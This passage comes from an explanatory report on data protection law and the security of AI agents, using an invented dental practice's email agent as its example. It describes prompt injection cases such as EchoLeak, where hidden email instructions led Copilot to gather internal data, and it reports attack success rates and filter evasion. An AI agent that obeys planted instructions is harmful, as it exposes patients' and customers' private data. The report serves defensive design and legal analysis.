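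Under the regulator's broad interpretation, the power to act includes changing the agent's long-term memory or copying sensitive information into another of the organisation's own systems. An agent can therefore have this power even if it never sends an email.

The dental agent as first designed has all three properties. The group can remove any one of them:

| Permitted pairing | Redesigned agent | What happens to Ruth's request | Main loss |
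|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive data | Reads any email, opens the sender's record and drafts a reply | A receptionist checks the draft, moves the appointment and sends the reply | Instant answers, especially at night |
| Sensitive data and the power to act | Ignores email and takes requests from menus on a patient website | Ruth logs in and picks a new slot, which the agent books | Questions in the patient's own words |
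| Untrusted input and the power to act | Answers any email immediately but cannot open patient records | Ruth receives general advice and the practice's phone number | Anything that depends on the patient's record |

The drafting agent keeps most of its original function, but it needs more restrictions than the table suggests. The AEPD's version of the rule prohibits any unsupervised action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation. The group would therefore have to block web requests and notes to long-term memory as well as outgoing emails. Checking 200 drafts a day at one minute each would take a receptionist more than three hours. The design also depends on the receptionist reading each draft before approving it.

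With the menu-based agent, the group must be able to trust the records as well as the requests. Ruth's file may contain letters from other clinics or text copied from an email, and either could include a planted instruction. A language model also adds little to this agent, since ordinary booking software can already move an appointment to another free slot.

The AEPD says that an agent of the third design must have no access to "sensitive information or personal data". Taken literally, this rules out answering patients' emails at all, because messages like Ruth's, which mentions her blood thinners, contain such data. A more practical reading would let the agent see one email at a time, with no memory and no access to the rest of the mailbox, and reply only to the sender. A hostile email could then extract little beyond what its author had written. But a regulator might not accept this reading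 for health data.

The group could use different designs for different tasks. For example, the third design could answer general questions overnight, and staff could check drafts during the day. The group would have to keep the agents' credentials and memories separate. If the night agent saved a hostile email as a note and the day agent later read it, the attacker's text would reach an agent with access to patient records.

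The AEPD warns that the rule is a general minimum focused on cybersecurity. It can be a good starting point, but an agent that follows it may still breach data protection law. If the drafting agent opened Ruth's entire record to answer a question about parking, it would satisfy the rule but breach the minimisation principle. The AEPD also expects deployers to consider whether incomplete or outdated information could affect a decision about someone, and whether extra limits apply because a decision uses special category data or concerns a child.

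The rule also does little about honest mistakes. The menu-based agent could still confuse two patients who share a name.

### How one patient's details reach another

Suppose the dental agent saves Ruth's request in its long-term memory as an example of how to reschedule an extraction. Many memory systems retrieve the past entries that most resemble the current message, even if those entries concern someone else. A week later, a patient named Tom writes that he has started taking blood thinners and needs to move his extraction. Ruth's entry is the closest match, so the system adds it to the model's input. The model's reply to Tom may then include how the practice handled Ruth's request.

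Ruth's sister would be even more likely to trigger this if she wrote to ask about the Thursday slot.

The AEPD warns that someone could also extract other people's details deliberately, for example by asking a series of harmless-looking questions and piecing the answers together. The regulator calls this model leakage.

The main remedy is to divide the memory into compartments. Designs range from a single store, where the agent chooses what to use, to memory separated by purpose, case and user. The dental group could keep its opening hours and policies in a shared compartment and give each patient a separate one. It should identify each patient's compartment by patient number, because families often share an email address.

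The database should enforce the division before the model receives anything. If the group only instructs the agent not to mention other patients, their details are still in the text the model works from. For the same reason, the AEPD distinguishes between switching memory off and telling an agent to disregard what it has stored. It suggests that deployers be able to switch off long-term storage for individual high-risk steps.

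Retention limits reduce the amount that can leak. The GDPR does not allow organisations to keep identifiable data for longer than they need it, and the AEPD recommends strict periods for each category. If the dental agent saved one entry per email, it would have 73,000 entries after a year, but never more than about 1,400 if it deleted each one after a week. The group would lose little, because the agent could look up the appointment again. The agent could also keep general rules that don't identify anyone, such as that patients on blood thinners need a dentist's advice before an extraction.

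The AEPD also recommends regularly removing outdated entries and unnecessary credentials from the agent's memory. This might have deleted the billing login before the agent used it for something else.

Ruth may also ask the group to erase her data. The right to erasure has exceptions, and the group will often have to keep her clinical record, but keeping the agent's notes about her would be harder to justify. Deleting the original note may not be enough if the agent has summarised it or used it to revise its working rules. The AEPD therefore wants organisations to be able to search an agent's memory and handle access, correction and erasure requests from the start. The group could test erasure by adding an invented patient, deleting her data, and checking whether the agent still has any information about her.

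Correcting an agent's memory matters because, as people who spoke to the ICO pointed out, one inaccurate entry could affect many later decisions. If the agent wrongly noted that Ruth was allergic to penicillin, correcting a single email that repeated the error would still leave it in the agent's memory.

### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let these businesses connect it to other services, such as email and their Salesforce customer databases. The connections used OAuth tokens, which let a program use a service without the user's password.

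According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a website for storing program code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took tokens belonging to Drift's customers.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the thief used these tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thief then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open further systems. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google's security researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

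How much a customer lost depended partly on what it had connected to Drift. The software company Elastic found that the incident had exposed one connected email account but had not affected its Salesforce data. Larsen and colleagues say that the thief could not have used the email tokens to reach other accounts at the same company. A customer that had connected only one mailbox was therefore partly protected even after Salesloft lost the token.

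Short-lived credentials might not have stopped the thefts, because the thief also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Restricting which internet addresses could use the tokens might have been more effective. Clari/Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses, so a customer whose systems enforced that list could have refused many of the thief's connections.

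Salesloft later shortened sessions on its internal systems and cut privileges to the lowest level each function needed, which suggests that these precautions were feasible. A claimant would want to know how the intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account and why the company had stored the tokens in its cloud systems. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained either.

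At least one proposed class action followed. Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, reports that the plaintiffs sued Salesloft and the property software company AppFolio in a Georgia federal court. They allege that an August breach exposed the personal information of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's customers. Filing in Georgia could matter because the state's courts have disagreed about whether businesses have a duty to protect personal data.

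Many other lawsuits over data stolen from Salesforce customers in 2025 concern different attacks. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused to combine 41 of them because each breach involved somebody tricking a particular Salesforce customer (*Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer*, 2025). In January 2026, a California judge combined 13 suits against Salesforce itself (Daily Journal, *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California*, 2026). In May, Salesforce asked the court to dismiss the combined case, and the Northern District of California's *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* lists a hearing for 29 October. A ruling on Salesforce's duties would not necessarily decide what Salesloft owed to the people whose data the Drift tokens exposed.

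### The password on McDonald's hiring chatbot

People often apply for jobs at McDonald's through Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. It asks for their contact details and the shifts they can work. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a login page for Paradox staff and tried "123456" as both the username and the password. This gave them administrator access to a test restaurant.

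They then found a second flaw, which was that changing the applicant number in a request returned another applicant's chat and contact details. The system checked that they were logged in but not whether they were allowed to see that record. Judging by the numbering, about 64 million records appeared to be accessible.

The researchers reported the flaws on 30 June, and Paradox disabled the login that day. According to Paradox, nobody had used the test account since 2019, and the researchers had viewed seven chats, five of which contained personal information. It said no other outsider had used the account.

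The exposure does not appear to have led to a court ruling or a fine. Applicants whose records nobody opened would struggle to show standing in an American federal court after *TransUnion*. They probably could not claim fixed damages under California's law either, because it covers only certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, not ordinary contact details.

Both incidents involved ordinary security lapses: a guessable password, a forgotten test account, a missing permission check and poorly protected stored keys. Neither required anyone to manipulate a language model, so a defendant could hardly argue that it didn't know better because AI was too new.

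Agents did add to the scale of the risk. Drift was valuable to a thief because hundreds of businesses had given it access to their systems. An agent that does more work for its users will usually need more connections, though any software that links many services will accumulate access keys, so the problem is not unique to AI. Chatbots can also collect more information than a fixed form, because people volunteer details in conversation.

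The missing permission check would be more dangerous in a tool that an agent uses. If the dental group's database accepted any patient number the agent supplied, an attacker would not need a staff login. An email that led the agent to supply another patient's number might be enough. A token that opens only the sender's appointments would block that request even if the email misled the agent.

### Do agents need broad access to be useful?

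The main objection to these limits is that context makes agents useful. Some of the developers and other interested parties the ICO consulted favoured giving agents access to a wide variety of information from the start, so that the agents could learn and produce more personal results. Others suggested that users might grant access gradually as a system proved itself.

The objection has some force in the dental group's case. An agent that sees only the diary could harm Ruth by moving her extraction without the special arrangements her blood thinners require.

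But the agent can avoid this mistake without seeing her medication list. The patient database could flag her appointment as one the agent must check with a dentist before changing. The flag still reveals something about Ruth, but far less than the list would. Much of the other context that helps the agent, such as opening hours, treatment lengths and aftercare advice, is not personal data.

This solution works only for needs that the group can anticipate, so it is less suitable for a personal assistant that might have to book a holiday in the morning and dispute a bill in the afternoon. The ICO accepts that such an assistant might need information about its user's preferences and past behaviour, and about other people the user deals with. It also warns that collecting so much information in one place increases the risk of surveillance and data breaches. It maintains that lawful development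 will depend on tools that manage access to personal data effectively, in answer to those who say that restrictions would significantly limit what agents can do.

The dental group can test the objection by starting with the narrowest practical access and recording which requests the agent has to pass to staff. If 30 of the 200 daily emails ask when a patient's next check-up is due, the group has a reason to let the agent see that date, though not to let it read the dentist's notes.

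## Defending agents against instructions planted in what they read

Narrow access limits what an attacker can steal through the dental agent, but the agent still has to read email from strangers. A language model receives the group's standing instruction and the stranger's email as a single stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from information, which is why prompt injection works.

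*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older weakness in websites. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database could never run the text. Language models have no such separation, so training a model to favour the group's instruction only makes it less likely to obey a planted one. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

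The dental agent is also harder to protect because it has to act on some of what patients email. When Ruth asks it to move her appointment, it should. A rule against acting on any request in an email would make the agent useless, so the group has to decide which requests a sender is entitled to make.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. In January 2025, researchers at the security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal a company's data by sending an employee an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) explains that the email looked innocent but contained hidden instructions. Copilot read them while scanning the mailbox and could then collect sensitive information from internal files. Emails, spreadsheets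 and chats were all at risk, even if the employee clicked on nothing.

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May, and had finished by the time Aim published its research on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took this long partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government-backed database of security flaws, rates it 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use.

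Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install, and for those five months they had no way of knowing the flaw existed. A court could hardly blame a deployer for failing to fix it, but could reasonably ask why Copilot had access to, say, every personnel file.

Deployers have had less excuse since EchoLeak became public, because the general risk is now easy to foresee. A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another critical flaw that could disclose information to an outsider. Microsoft put it in the same broad category as EchoLeak, command injection, and said it had already fixed the flaw and that nobody had exploited it.

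### How often attacks succeed

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), which reports the company's tests of the model Claude Fable 5.1. The security firm Gray Swan built one of the tests with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from public hacking competitions because they worked against many models. Successful attacks make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending private data to an outsider.

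Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% of the time when the attacker had 15. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 did worst when it controlled a screen (4.1% after 15 attempts). No attack succeeded when it worked through tools, as the dental agent does.

These results are encouraging, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can adapt. Gray Swan also tested the models with an automated attacker that had learned from earlier attempts and had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the results with and without Anthropic's filter, which inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All the models shown used extended reasoning.

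| Attacker | Model | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken at least once, no filter | Scenarios broken at least once, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Original | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Original | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Stronger | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
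| Stronger | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The filter stopped more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's otherwise successful attempts on Fable 5.1, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and real attackers seldom know their target so well or get so many tries unnoticed.

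The figures for Fable 5.1 also depend on a second model. When one of Anthropic's other safety filters suspects that a request involves hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests in the stronger test, including all those in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A deployer that chooses a model for its security may therefore be relying partly on a different one.

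Results also vary with the agent's task. In a test that made ten attacks in each of 110 browser environments, 29 of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the success rate to 0.5% for the older Opus 4.8.

OpenAI reports separate figures for direct attacks, in which users try to override the developer's instructions, and indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads. Its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The indirect figure matters more to the dental group, and means about 2.9% of attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent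 Risks* gives rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for three versions of the earlier GPT-5.6, and warns that these are not probabilities of a real breach.

These numbers are not a fair basis for ranking the two companies, since the attacks were different. Even one model's score can change a good deal between versions of a test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure was 4.8% in the September card, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed the set-up.

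PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, while developers have an interest in reporting few of them.

### What a rate per attempt means

A success rate of 2.9% sounds low, but sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

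1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 24 emails and a 95% chance after about 103. The dental group receives 200 emails a day, so it might not notice that many extra emails. At 0.1% per attempt, an even chance would take about 693 emails, which staff or a simple limit on messages per sender would be more likely to catch.

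In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten and more than 99% after 100. One likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are easy to break while others withstand almost every attack. The formula shows that risk grows with repeated attempts but can overstate how much, so a deployer should ask its vendor for success rates measured over many attempts.

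The number of targets matters too. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If many dental practices used the same agent, an attacker could perfect an email against one practice and then send it to the rest.

The P in Learned Hand's formula is the yearly probability of a loss. None of these figures measures that, because it also depends on how many people attack the practice, how often they try, and whether other safeguards stop a hijacked agent from doing damage. An expert witness who multiplied a benchmark score by the value of 40,000 records would probably misjudge the expected loss by a wide margin.

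### Leaks without an attacker

An agent may also disclose personal data because it misjudges what is appropriate to share. The best-known test of this, *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), has 493 situations in which an agent has already looked through material such as emails and calendars and must now write a message. The researchers checked whether the message revealed anything it should not have. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

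*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested models that remember facts about their users. Each invented user had more than 100 personal details, some suitable to share for a given task and some not. GPT-5 improperly revealed 0.1% of the details after one task but 9.6% after 40 different tasks. Running the same request five times brought the figure to 25.1%, which suggests that the model was inconsistent about which details it revealed. Models that leaked less also tended to leave out information that the task needed.

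If a dental group's agent replies to Ruth once without mentioning her sister's treatment, that is weak evidence that it will leave the treatment out every time.

Defences against prompt injection help little here, because there is no planted instruction to detect. The group has to keep the sister's treatment out of the model's input or check the reply before it goes out.

### What each defence costs and what it misses

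| Defence | How it works | Main cost | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | The developer trains the model to resist planted instructions | Mostly borne by the developer | Attacks unlike those used in training |
| Input filter | A program or second model inspects material before the agent uses it | Slower replies, extra computing and false alarms | Disguised instructions and the agent's own mistakes |
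| Output filter | A program checks the agent's messages and tool calls before they take effect | Blocked legitimate actions | Harm through actions the rules allow |
| Separation of instructions and data | The model that reads strangers' text cannot choose which tools to use | Redesign and less flexibility | False information within a permitted request |

Training is the easiest defence for a dental group to use, since it comes with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI developed to find weaknesses before release and trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. Such training can make most attacks fail, but the deployer cannot inspect what the model has learned or be sure how it will respond to a new attack.

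Input filters have a similar weakness. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. A filter that uses a small language model can miss an instruction disguised as a puzzle, which the agent's larger model then decodes and follows. But a filter as capable as the agent's own model makes every request slower and more expensive, according to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*.

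False alarms are another drawback. If a filter wrongly stopped 1% of genuine emails, staff at the dental group would deal with two false alarms a day. That is manageable as long as the blocked emails go to a receptionist rather than disappear.

Output filters can be more dependable because the group can write some of them as ordinary code. The recipient check, for example, works the same way whatever instructions the email contains. But it would not stop the agent from following a planted instruction to cancel all of Thursday's appointments. The group would also need to limit diary changes. David C recommends focusing on fixed limits of this kind.

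Designs that separate instructions from data offer stronger protection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system with two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden uses. On a test of office and banking tasks, the system completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That seems a modest loss for protection that does not depend on recognising an attack.

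The dental agent doesn't fit this design neatly, because the request comes from an outsider. The group could adapt it by having the first model only turn each email into a short form, with fields such as "move appointment" and a preferred day. Ordinary booking software would then act on the form, using only the sender's own record. At worst, a planted instruction could cause an unwanted change to one patient's appointment. But the form would need a separate box for Ruth's remark about blood thinners, or the dentist might never see it.

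These defences work best together, because an attack then has to get past all of them. Anthropic's browser safeguards, for example, inspect both what the agent reads and what it tries to do. But one layer can interfere with another. The filter that sent Fable 5.1's coding requests to an older model was meant to prevent misuse by hackers, but in Gray Swan's tests it made prompt injection more likely to succeed.

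### Testing before release and after every change

The dental group cannot tell from developers' figures whether its agent is safe, because no developer has tested it with the group's diary, instructions and patient database. The group, or more realistically its vendor, should test the complete system with invented patient records before it handles real ones.

The AEPD lists "golden testing" among its measures for the continuous assessment of agents. In software development, this generally means running a program on a fixed set of cases and comparing the results with answers people have already approved. The group's set might include two patients with the same name, a mother asking about her adult son, an email from a forged address, and harmless versions of planted instructions. For each case, a dentist or manager would write down which records the agent may open, what it may reveal and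 when it must stop.

An agent can answer the same email differently each time, so one run of each case is not enough. If an agent passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%, or two flawed replies a day at the dental group. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the group would need about 30,000 clean runs. It would do better to test heavily for the most harmful failures and prevent them with fixed limits where it can.

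A fixed set of test attacks helps the vendor check whether a change has made the agent worse, but it is poor at revealing new attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can create a false sense of security. The vendor should therefore also have people or software look for new attacks, and add any that succeed to the set.

The group should repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions, a tool or the vendor changes. A more advanced model can be less safe. Without the filter, attempts by Gray Swan's original attacker succeeded about 30 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Sonnet 5. A vendor that moved its customers from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 for better answers could weaken this protection without anyone making an obvious mistake.

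The contract needs to cover model changes, because the vendor's duty to announce new subcontractors does not apply to a switch to another model from the same company. The group should ask for notice of model changes, a list of any fallback models, and the results of the vendor's repeat tests. Urgent security fixes, such as the one for EchoLeak, should not wait for customers to run their tests. Customers should test immediately afterwards instead.

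A small practice cannot do all of this itself, but it can reasonably be expected to ask for the vendor's results, try a few dozen cases of its own and keep a record of both. If a vendor refuses to provide any results, the practice has a good reason to choose another.

### If no defence is complete

The dental group could argue that it acted reasonably if it bought the best defences available. Its patients benefit from quick answers, and its receptionists make mistakes too. If the group chose a model with good published results and switched on every safeguard, a claimant might struggle to name a better product it should have bought.

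But "best available" is hard to define. Fable 5.1 was more resistant than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark and against the stronger adaptive attacker, but less resistant against the original adaptive attacker. A rule requiring the best model would also force deployers to change models every few weeks. A better test is whether a deployer chose a model with credible results for similar work and kept its safeguards up to date. A regulator might apply the "state of the art" factor in the same way.

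A more serious problem is that buying better defences doesn't limit the harm a successful attack can do. In the earlier invented example, the expected loss from a leak of every patient record is $120,000 a year. If the agent could open only the sender's record, each successful attack would expose at most one patient, at a cost of $150. Even 100 successful attacks a year would then cost at most $15,000.

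This is the main argument for a narrower task, and it is close to the NCSC's position. David C passes on a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent could see and change only what Ruth can while reading an email from her, and could do almost nothing while reading one from a stranger.

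According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The limits matter fairly little for the dental group, since patients mostly ask about their own appointments. They would matter much more for a personal assistant that must read a stranger's invitation, check its user's calendar and reply. The rule also relies on knowing who sent the email, and addresses can be forged. That is a reason to prefer the AEPD's stricter Rule of 2 for health data, under which even an agent limited to one patient's record would need supervision.

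Some tasks cannot be narrowed enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate that risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". For instance, a women's refuge might want an agent to answer emails and look up where residents are staying. One disclosure could get somebody killed, and staff could answer the emails by hand, so it is hard to see what filter would make that deployment reasonable.

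This is non-binding advice from one official at a cybersecurity agency, but the GDPR contains a procedure that can lead to the same result. Under Article 35, a controller must assess the impact of processing that is likely to create a high risk, including large-scale processing of health data. If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before starting. The regulator can then forbid the processing. A controller that found such a risk and went ahead without consulting the regulator would be in breach even if no attack occurred.

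Negligence law has no such procedure. Courts usually consider how a defendant carried out an activity and rarely hold that a lawful business should not have undertaken it at all. But a claimant can often avoid that larger question by describing the fault more narrowly, for example as connecting an unsupervised agent to both a public mailbox and the full patient database. The defendant then has to explain why it did not use an available, safer design.

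Refusing to use agents also has drawbacks. The AEPD warns that rejecting the technology irrationally can be as harmful as accepting it uncritically, and mentions that agents could improve data protection. For example, an agent that finds and removes unnecessary copies of patient records might make the dental group safer. If that agent never read outside material and could not send anything out, the case for banning it would be weak.

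The dental group's original design would therefore be hard to defend no matter how well its model scored, because the group could offer nearly the same service with far less at risk. A narrower agent would still benefit from better models and filters, and their failures would do limited damage there.

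## When a person must approve or supervise the agent

The version of the dental agent that only drafts replies depends on a receptionist reading each draft before sending it. If she approves drafts without reading them, the agent is effectively unsupervised again, and replies take longer than they did with the original version. The group therefore has to decide which actions need human review, and whether the reviewer can realistically catch a mistake.

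### Four levels of autonomy

The AEPD describes four ways to divide work between an agent and a person, in order of increasing autonomy. In the first, "the agent proposes, the human operates". In the second, the two collaborate. In the third, the agent operates but consults a person or waits for approval. In the fourth, the agent operates while a person observes.

The AEPD treats the level of human supervision as the controller's own design decision, and expects the controller to set it for each kind of processing based on evidence and to document the reasons. A dental group, for example, could hardly blame the vendor's default settings, because it could have changed them or chosen a different product.

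The group might place its tasks as follows:

| Task | Worst likely result | Can staff undo it? | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the opening hours | A wasted journey | Mostly, with a correction | Agent operates, person observes |
| Moving a check-up to a free slot | Inconvenience | Yes, until somebody takes the old slot | Agent operates, person observes |
| Replying with details from a patient's record | A stranger learns about her health | No | Agent operates, person approves |
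| Preparing a referral letter | A surgeon relies on the wrong drug list | Only if somebody notices in time | Agent and dentist collaborate |
| Advising Ruth about her blood thinners | Serious bleeding or a stroke | No | Agent proposes, dentist operates |

Ruth's email contains both a diary request and a medical question, so the group should set the level for each action, not for each email.

Whether staff can undo an agent's action often depends on how quickly they notice it. The group could keep Ruth's old slot free for an hour after the agent moves her appointment. It could also hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, but this only helps if a person or a program checks them during the delay. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that rolling back an agent's actions requires a clearly defined safe state to return to. A saved copy of yesterday's diary can provide one, but there is no such state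 to return to once a stranger has read an email.

### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. European regulators have said since 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so Article 22 still applies if a reviewer approves every result.

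An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Decisions based on health data need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million over software that suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports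 that no human reviewed the deactivations and that Uber has appealed.

The nearest equivalent at the dental group would be an agent that removed patients from the practice's list after two missed appointments. The AEPD's tests for a significant effect include whether a decision has a lasting impact on someone or leads to their exclusion, and removing a patient could meet both. Moving a routine check-up by a day almost certainly wouldn't count as a significant effect.

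An organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the dental agent labels each email "urgent" or "routine" and the receptionists always follow the label, the labelling may also count as an automated decision.

### The looser British rules, and why patients fall outside them

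The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards". For example, a dental group in Manchester could now let software reject job applicants on its own, provided the group told them, let them respond and contest the result, and offered human intervention.

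Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* notes that the relaxation does not extend to special category data. The group's position on patients has therefore changed little. Under the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency makes automated decisions if nobody is meaningfully involved. By contrast, using AI to summarise a meeting would usually fall outside the rules because it has no significant effect on anyone.

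British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, meaningful involvement requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply this requirement inconsistently.

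The ICO's consultation on the draft closed in May, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow, and it will matter more than the current draft because, as Rijo explains, the ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law.

### An email that decides nothing

If the agent emails Ruth's drug history to a stranger, Article 22 probably does not apply, because the agent has made no decision about her rights or her treatment. But the group has still disclosed her health data without authority and may have breached its duty to keep the data secure. The AEPD likewise warns that letting an agent send emails or transfer files can affect confidentiality even when Article 22 does not cover the action.

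A deployer that checks only whether Article 22 applies could therefore leave its most dangerous action unsupervised. The reason to have a person approve the email is the general duty to take appropriate measures, which allows the group to use a different safeguard if it works better.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, and only from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. If the dental group used an agent to screen job applicants, Article 14 would require the provider to design it so that people could understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design would also have to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

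Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if it presents certain risks. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers need not implement the oversight measures that providers specify. They may underestimate Article 26, which also requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions. If the instructions say that a manager must review every rejection, a deployer that skips the review will find it hard to claim that it followed them.

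Their other criticism is more persuasive. Article 14 relies on people being able to follow a system's actions in real time and reverse them, but agents may act too fast to follow and may take steps that nobody can undo. According to Nannini and colleagues, the technical standards meant to fill in the detail were still working drafts in early 2026.

### How well people catch mistakes

The AEPD cites *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), a study of automation bias in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. The participants checked too little of the information they needed to verify the program's advice, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Participants who had seen the program fail during training checked more.

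Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

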